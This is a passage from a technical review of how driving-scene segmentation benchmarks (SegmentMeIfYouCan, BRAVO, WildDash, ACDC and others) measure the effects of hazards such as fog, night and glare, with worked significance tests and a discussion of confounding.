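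In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) collected 100 street images with objects that fit none of the Cityscapes classes, such as animals and unusual vehicles, and 327 images of obstacles on the road. Models must score how unfamiliar each pixel is. The best method in the original paper achieved an area under the precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to average precision, of 85.5% on the first set. It did less well at finding whole unfamiliar regions. At a required overlap of 50%, it missed 115 of 262 and raised 421 false alarms. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark can't certify that a system is fit for the road. They also left 85 images of night and extreme weather out of their experiments because these differed too much from the rest, so the results don't cover unfamiliar objects in a snowstorm.

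The BRAVO challenge tested models on both visual hazards and unknown objects. In *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) combined real images of fog, night, rain and snow with images from SegmentMeIfYouCan. They also included Cityscapes scenes with added artificial raindrops, lens flare, foreign objects or unusual backgrounds. They calculated one score for labelling known content, including how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and another for detecting unknown objects. The two scores were practically uncorrelated across the submissions (−0.05), so a developer can't infer one ability from the other.

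The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low. One entry scored 66.3% for known content and 22.5% for unknown objects, for an index of 33.6%. With the WildDash weights, it would have scored about 58%. The best entry reached 77.9%. Participants in a second track could also train on other datasets, including WildDash 2, but the best result there was only 62.6%.

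SegmentMeIfYouCan is now nearly solved as measured by average precision, but high scores on it have not carried over to other street images. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.9% on its 100 images with unfamiliar objects and 95.5% on those with obstacles. When trained on Cityscapes, the same method reached only 32.1% and 28.7% on the two sets of unfamiliar objects in ISSU, a larger benchmark from 2025 that labels known and unknown content in the same images. RbA, an older method, scored 94.5% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan images but only 56.4% and 24.6% on ISSU.

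ISSU also shows that a more cautious threshold for unknown objects makes labelling less accurate. On one of its sets, SAFe labelled known classes with an mIoU of 52.7%. With the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the unknown pixels, SAFe scored only 24.5% on a version of mIoU that includes errors involving unknown content. SAFe also takes 7.7 seconds per image, so for now it is more useful for checking recordings than for driving.

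Recent benchmarks add more difficult conditions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises older test sets for resembling Cityscapes and introduces ComsAmy, which shows unknown objects in varied weather and complex traffic. For *DriveOSS* (2026), Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues recorded 52 real driving scenes for 3D segmentation in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. They found that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current systems.

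None of these later benchmarks seems to include a black frame, a broken connection or a covered lens, so WildDash is still the better example to follow for testing a failed camera. The later benchmarks also have a gap for low sun. BRAVO's artificial flares resemble it, but the challenge doesn't score the pixels hidden by the brightest part of a flare, and its score for unknown content doesn't use the flare images. A model that marked those pixels as unreadable would therefore score no better than one that labelled them as open road.

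## Testing whether the tagged hazards lower performance

A dataset can contain every hazard on the checklist and still be easy. If a model labels 50 foggy images as accurately as 50 clear ones, the foggy images raise the coverage score without making the test harder. The fog may be too thin to matter, in which case the dataset needs images with denser fog, or the model may handle fog well. Running an older or weaker model on the same images helps to distinguish the two, because thin fog shouldn't lower that model's accuracy either.

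Hazard impact is the relative loss of performance on images with a hazard compared with images without it. If a model scores 40% on clear images and 30% on foggy ones, the impact of fog is 25%. However, the two groups of images can also differ by chance or in ways unrelated to fog.

### Comparing areas within stereo images

The AIT group's first test avoided much of this problem by comparing areas within images. For the 2017 journal paper reprinted in Zendel's thesis, the group ran six stereo algorithms on two Middlebury datasets and KITTI. A pixel counted as wrong if the algorithm gave no result for it or misjudged its shift between the left and right images by two pixels or more. The group then calculated the error rate inside four kinds of mask.

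| Mask | Pixels included |
|---|---|
| Outline | The area that an expert had drawn around a hazard |
| Box | A box of the same size, centred on the hazard |
| Random box | A box of the same size at a random position in the same image, repeated 100 times |
| Whole image | Everything except a strip at the left edge, in all images |

The random boxes are the most useful control. Small areas might have unusual error rates just because they are small, and images with hazards might be harder throughout. The random boxes are also small and in images with hazards, but they are placed at random rather than on the hazards.

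The next table shows the error rate inside the outlines divided by the error rate for the whole image. SAD, the simplest algorithm, dates from 1998, and SCAA, the newest, from 2014. The last column gives the result of a significance test.

| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI | z value, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 4.79 |
| Census | 1.89 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 5.95 |
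| SGBM | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 4.89 |
| CVF | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 2.19 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.31 | 4.03 |
| SCAA | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.07 | 0.87 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, so every algorithm made more errors inside the outlines on every dataset. The lowest and highest ratios, 1.07 and 2.31, both come from KITTI, where missing ground truth makes the results erratic.

The test is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each image, it takes the difference between the error rates in two masks. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks, counting those in one direction as positive and those in the other as negative. If the choice of mask makes no difference, the sum for N images should be near zero, with a standard deviation of

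σ = √(N × (N + 1) × (2N + 1) / 6)

The z value is the sum divided by σ. By chance alone, z falls below −1.96 or above 1.96 about 5% of the time.

If ten images all have more errors inside the outline, the ranks add up to 55, σ is 19.6, and z is 2.8. If the two images with the smallest differences instead have fewer errors inside it, z falls only to 2.5. If the two with the largest differences do, z falls to 0.9, which is no longer significant.

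Across all six algorithms, z is 9.64 for outlines against whole images and 8.53 for outlines against random boxes. Random boxes and whole images don't differ significantly (z = 1.10). The extra errors therefore come from the places the experts marked, not from the size of the areas or the choice of images.

The overall z of 9.64 is somewhat inflated because the test treats six algorithms' results on the same image as independent. In the worst case, if all six had behaved identically, z would be 9.64/√6, or about 3.9, which would still be highly significant.

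SCAA is the exception, since none of its comparisons reached significance. Its error rate was almost double inside the outlines on Middlebury 2014, but 62 of the 98 images with marked hazards come from KITTI, where the ratio was only 1.07. Newer algorithms also made fewer errors in general. An auditor therefore can't assume that a hazard that caused errors in older software will cause them in the next version, and should repeat the test when the software changes.

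The experiment also does not show how much the catalogue contributed. The experts knew stereo vision well and might have outlined many of the same blank walls and reflections without a list. A second group working without the catalogue would have shown whether it helped the experts find difficult areas they would otherwise have missed.

### Are hazard images among the hardest?

*Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, also reprinted in Zendel's thesis, tests for the same effect on whole images. The researchers ran stereo algorithms, including a neural network, on the five groups of datasets from their audit. They sorted the images into five bins by the share of pixels with an error of more than four pixels, from under 5% to over 50%. In every dataset and for every algorithm, images with an accepted hazard were overrepresented in the hardest bins and underrepresented in the easiest.

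The paper shows its results in charts but reports no significance test. Its selection rules favoured the image with the strongest effect, so the results apply more to good examples of hazards than to typical ones.

In another experiment, 13 hazard images from the animated film Sintel separated the algorithms about as well as 13 random images, but the hazard images also gave clues to why an algorithm failed. Picking the images with the highest errors would be quicker, but Zendel et al. warn that this strongly favours whatever the chosen metric measures and can fill the test with near-duplicates of one difficult scene.

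### The WildDash impact score

WildDash has no outlines, only a severity grade for each hazard cluster in each image. Zendel and colleagues therefore calculated the mIoU separately for images graded none, low and high, and combined the three scores:

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low)

For overexposure, their best model scored 32.2% on images graded none, 23.5% on low and 17.0% on high. The impact is 1 minus the smaller of the low and high scores divided by the larger of the none and low scores. This gives 1 − 17.0 / 32.2 = 0.47, a loss of nearly half the score.

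(Copying the formula from the paper's PDF gives a version with "none" and "high" swapped, which would make this impact zero. The version above reproduces the paper's results and matches the one on the WildDash website.)

The last column of the table is calculated here and simply compares high with none.

| Cluster | None | Low | High | Published impact | Change from none to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
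| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 | +6% |
| Coverage | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 | −8% |
| Distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 | −15% |
| Hood | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 | −32% |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 | +15% |
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 | −47% |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 | −3% |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 | −34% |
| Variations | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 | −4% |
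| Windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 | −13% |

The model did better on very blurred images than on sharp ones, but the published score for blur is a loss of 8%, and the paper lists blur among the high-impact hazards. The published impact of occlusion is 5%, although the model scored lowest on images with no occlusion.

This happens because the score can't be negative. The smaller of low and high is at most low, and the larger of none and low is at least low, so the fraction never exceeds 1. According to its website, WildDash cuts off improvements at zero, but the formula never produces a negative score.

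Random variation alone therefore looks like a drop in performance. Suppose a hazard has no effect, and chance gives the three severity groups scores of 28%, 30% and 32% in some order. Of the six possible orders, three give an impact of 12.5%, two give 6% to 7%, and one, in which the score rises with severity, gives zero. The average is about 8%, the same as the published impact of blur. Comparing the high-severity group directly with the group without the hazard gives an average close to zero, because the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

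Zendel and colleagues put the low group in both the numerator and the denominator because its images lie on the border between harmless and harmful. That view is sensible, but it would be better to publish all three scores and a loss that can be negative. A steady fall in score from none to low to high is also more convincing evidence that a hazard lowers performance than one large gap. The scores for overexposure and hood fall steadily, while the underexposure score hardly changes until the severity is high.

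### Significance tests in WildDash 2

For WildDash 2, Zendel and colleagues kept the formula but used panoptic quality (PQ) instead of mIoU, and added a significance test. PQ is the product of two parts:

PQ = segmentation quality × recognition quality

Segmentation quality is the average IoU of the correctly matched segments, and recognition quality falls when a model misses segments or reports ones that aren't there. In the earlier example with four cars, these are 80% and 75%, which multiply to give the PQ of 60%. Reporting the two parts for each hazard would show whether fog makes a model outline cars inaccurately or miss them, but the published impacts use only the combined score.

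The analysis used the Mann–Whitney U test because the images with a hazard aren't matched to images without it. The test compares every image in one group with every image in the other and counts how often the hazard image scores lower. It works with groups of different sizes and assumes no particular shape for the score distribution.

Suppose three foggy images have a PQ of 20%, 25% and 40%, and four clear ones have 30%, 35%, 45% and 50%. If each foggy image is paired with each clear one, the foggy image is worse in 10 of the 12 pairs. If fog had no effect, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur with a probability of 0.23, which is the p-value. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so this one would not usually count as significant.

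The table shows the drop in PQ and the p-value for the two models from the 2022 paper. Model A was trained only on Mapillary Vistas, and model B was trained further on a mix that included WildDash 2 images.

| Cluster | Model A: loss | Model A: p | Model B: loss | Model B: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 22.6% | 0.0028 | 15.5% | 0.0588 |
| Coverage | 46.6% | 0.0002 | 21.0% | 0.0008 |
| Distortion | 0.0% | 0.0967 | 0.0% | 0.0914 |
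| Hood | 8.8% | 0.0694 | 6.3% | 0.0191 |
| Occlusion | 3.3% | 0.0202 | 2.6% | 0.1165 |
| Overexposure | 15.7% | 0.0060 | 6.7% | 0.0595 |
| Particles | 30.0% | 0.0007 | 14.8% | 0.0595 |
| Windscreen | 28.7% | 0.0015 | 26.3% | 0.0028 |
| Underexposure | 28.4% | 0.0003 | 11.0% | 0.0057 |
| Variations | 12.3% | 0.1502 | 6.1% | 0.1115 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, seven hazards are significant for model A and four for model B. The paper describes all hazards except distortion and variations as clearly significant for model A, but the p-value for hood is 0.0694, above the threshold. Another passage omits hood from the list of significant hazards and notes that it had a significant effect on one class, the recording vehicle itself. With 26 classes and ten hazards, there are 260 such comparisons, and about 13 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

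Even ten tests need a stricter threshold, just as ten separate confidence limits do. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. At that threshold, five hazards remain significant for model A (blur, coverage, particles, windscreen and underexposure) and two for model B (coverage and windscreen).

Holm's method protects equally well against false alarms but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This adds overexposure for model A and underexposure for model B to the significant results.

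A p-value depends on the number of affected images as well as the size of the loss. Occlusion lowers model A's performance by only 3.3%, but the effect is significant before correction, probably because three quarters of WildDash 2's images contain some occlusion. The 12.3% loss from unusual vehicles and clothing isn't significant, but the hidden benchmark probably has only about four images with high severity for this hazard. An auditor should report the effect of such a hazard as undecided instead of calling the hazard harmless.

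Model B's p-values are mostly higher, which Zendel and colleagues take as a sign that it generalises better. The smaller losses support that, but a rise in p-value from 0.003 to 0.059 isn't by itself evidence of improvement. Both models labelled the same images, so the researchers could have tested the improvement directly with the paired Wilcoxon test. The further training more than halved the loss from road coverage but barely changed the loss from the windscreen, so a developer shouldn't expect more data to reduce every weakness equally.

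The three models on the panoptic leaderboard show a similar pattern. They lose 33% to 39% on images with windscreen problems, 22% to 42% with particles and 20% to 28% with underexposure, but only 7% to 15% with overexposure. In 2018, overexposure had the highest impact and particles the lowest. The images, models and metric have all changed since then, and any of these could explain the difference, so an old ranking of hazards is a poor guide to a new model's weaknesses.

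### When something else explains the loss

According to the WildDash website, a 10% impact for blur means an expected performance loss of 10% compared with a similar image without noticeable blur. This is true only if the blurred and unblurred images are otherwise similar. If blurred images come more often from motorways, old cameras or rainy countries, the blur score also includes the effects of those differences, a problem statisticians call confounding.

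Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) report in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* that their object detector had an average precision of 53.0% on foggy images but only 32.3% on clear ones. They found that the clear images had the highest proportion of small objects and more objects of difficult classes, which probably outweighed the advantage of good visibility. Fog would have appeared harmless on a simple impact score. A significance test would not have helped, because the difference between the groups is real even though fog didn't cause it.

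In the 2018 WildDash results, the best model scored 31.3% in cities and 24.5% on motorways, so a difference in road type could be mistaken for an effect of glare. Suppose glare has no effect, but 80% of the images without glare show cities and 80% of those with glare show motorways. The expected scores are then about 29.9% without glare and 25.9% with it, and glare appears to lower the score by 4 percentage points, or 14%.

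In the same figures, severely overexposed images scored 17.0%, below the lowest score for any road type (19.6%, in tunnels). No mix of road types could bring the average down that far, so something else must have contributed, most likely the overexposure itself.

The evidence that the bonnet itself lowers performance is weaker. The 2018 task had no class for the recording car, so pixels showing its bonnet probably didn't count towards the score. Much of the 32% loss may come from something else that goes with a visible bonnet, such as the camera's position or the kind of dashcam. In WildDash 2, which does have a class for the recording car, the loss is 9% or less for all five models.

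Hazards also confound each other. Rain puts drops in the air, on the windscreen and on the road, so a single wet image can lower the scores of three clusters. Even if only the drops on the windscreen lower performance, particles and coverage will still appear harmful.

### Matched images

One remedy is to photograph the same place with and without the hazard. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) did this on Swiss roads. They drove each route once in fog, rain, snow or darkness and once in clear daylight, then used GPS to match every difficult image to a clear one from nearly the same viewpoint. The dataset has 4,006 pairs, about a quarter for each condition. Each difficult recording has only one of the four conditions.

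An auditor can test a hazard's impact by scoring the model on both images in each pair and applying the Wilcoxon test to the differences in score. Both images show the same place, so country, road type and buildings don't affect the difference. Shapiro and colleagues used ACDC, but their table compares the foggy images with all the clear ones, not only those of the same places, so differences between places can still affect the result.

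Some differences remain even within pairs. Traffic changes between drives, so a lorry may fill half of one image and be missing from the other. Sakaridis and colleagues also mounted the camera in front of the windscreen in clear weather and at night, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. The loss in rain may therefore include the effect of the glass and the drops on it. This doesn't affect the comparison between night and day.

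Matched images would be fairly easy to collect for a low sun. A developer could drive west along a road on a clear evening, then repeat the drive on another day when the sun is higher, with the same camera mounted in the same place. The road and buildings would be the same in both sets of images, though the parked cars would differ. Adding artificial glare to existing images would match the pairs perfectly, but the result would apply to real driving only if the glare were realistic.

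Matched results should also be split by class, because a developer who looks only at the average can pick the wrong priority for pedestrian safety. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of the DeepLabv3+ network on each condition and tested it on that condition. The mIoU was higher in fog (68.7%) than at night (59.2%), but the IoU for people was lower in fog (53.5%) than at night (67.4%). The researchers suspect that this is because fog reduces contrast most at a distance, where people are already only a few pixels high.

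### Adjusting for all the tags at once

Matched images aren't available for dashcam videos that other people recorded, so an auditor can instead compare images with and without glare separately for each type of road. In the invented motorway example, the scores with and without glare would be equal within each road type, and the apparent loss of 14% would disappear.

With many tags, these groups soon become too small, and regression is more practical. It estimates all the effects together, for example as

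score of an image = a + b1 × (high overexposure) + b2 × (high particles) + … + c × (motorway) + …

Each tag is 1 if it applies to the image and 0 otherwise. If b1 is −8, strong overexposure lowers the score by eight points when the other tags stay the same.

Each of WildDash's ten clusters needs two such terms, one for low severity and one for high. The tags for surroundings and road shape add ten more, making 30. The first benchmark's 141 ordinary images would give fewer than five images per term, too few for reliable estimates. WildDash 2's hidden benchmark has 632 ordinary images, or about 21 per term. That is workable for common hazards, but not for strong distortion, which appears in at most one image. There would also be too few images for a separate term for each country, though terms for continents might be feasible.

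Regression can't separate the effects of hazards that always occur together, such as rain in the air and drops on the windscreen. It also can't adjust for untagged factors such as camera quality, which matters for WildDash because its images come from many dashcams. Images from the same video would share a camera, so an auditor should treat them as a group when estimating uncertainty.

Outlining a hazard within the image, as in the stereo experiment, avoids much of this confounding because the marked area and the rest of the image share the same road, country and camera. This works for a glare spot or a smear on the glass, but not for darkness or dense fog, which leave no unaffected area for comparison.

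### Do the same hazards still hurt?

Most recent results broken down by real condition come from ACDC. The table lists mIoU for segmentation models from three publications. The SegFormer-B5 results come from *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey of methods that let a model adjust itself to new images without labels. REIN adds a small trainable part to a large pretrained vision model.

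| Model and training images | Source | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | Sakaridis and colleagues | – | 45.7% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 25.0% |
| SegFormer-B5, Cityscapes | *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) | – | 69.2% | 59.8% | 57.5% | 40.3% |
| REIN, clear images only | Shapiro and colleagues | 78.6% | 83.5% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 57.8% |
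| REIN, all conditions | Shapiro and colleagues | 78.8% | 85.5% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 62.1% |

The rows don't all use the same part of ACDC, so comparing conditions within a row is more reliable than comparing models.

Darkness is still the hardest condition in every row. REIN loses 26% of its clear-weather score at night, and still loses 21% after training on real images of all four conditions. *LiDSeg*, from November 2026, reaches only 54.9% to 56.0% at night, its weakest condition, and remains below HRNet-W48, a network in use by 2021. Letting a model adjust itself hardly narrows the gap between conditions. In the 2026 survey, a method called SVDP raises SegFormer's score by about four points in every condition, so night stays almost 29 points behind fog.

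Part of the loss at night is unavoidable for a model that is given only one image. ACDC's annotators could look at the matching daytime image and the surrounding video, so they labelled areas that nobody could recognise in the dark image alone. A model loses points for getting such an area wrong, although marking it as unreadable would be safer than guessing.

Fog, rain and snow look much less harmful than they used to. REIN scores about the same in rain as in clear weather, and higher in fog, even without foggy training images. Given what Shapiro and colleagues found about object sizes, this doesn't prove that fog is harmless, but it suggests that any remaining effect on the average is small enough for other differences between the images to hide.

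Fog, rain and snow also have more in common with each other than with night. Sakaridis and colleagues found that a network trained only on snow scored 69.3% in rain, close to the 73.5% of one trained on rain, but only 38.0% at night. *LiDSeg* reports similar transfer between fog, rain and snow, and attributes it to the way all three scatter and weaken light roughly equally across colour channels. A developer who lacks foggy training images may therefore benefit somewhat from rainy or snowy ones, but needs real night images to train for night. The test set still needs all four conditions, because only a test in fog can show whether training on rain or snow worked for fog.

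ACDC doesn't evaluate the effects of glare, smears on the windscreen, blur or a visible bonnet, so none of these results shows whether such hazards still lower current models' performance. The latest impact scores for them seem to be from WildDash 2, whose 2022 models are well behind today's. WildDash has no separate score for a low sun because it combines it with every other kind of overexposure. A developer who needs one has to tag low-sun images separately and run the current model on them.
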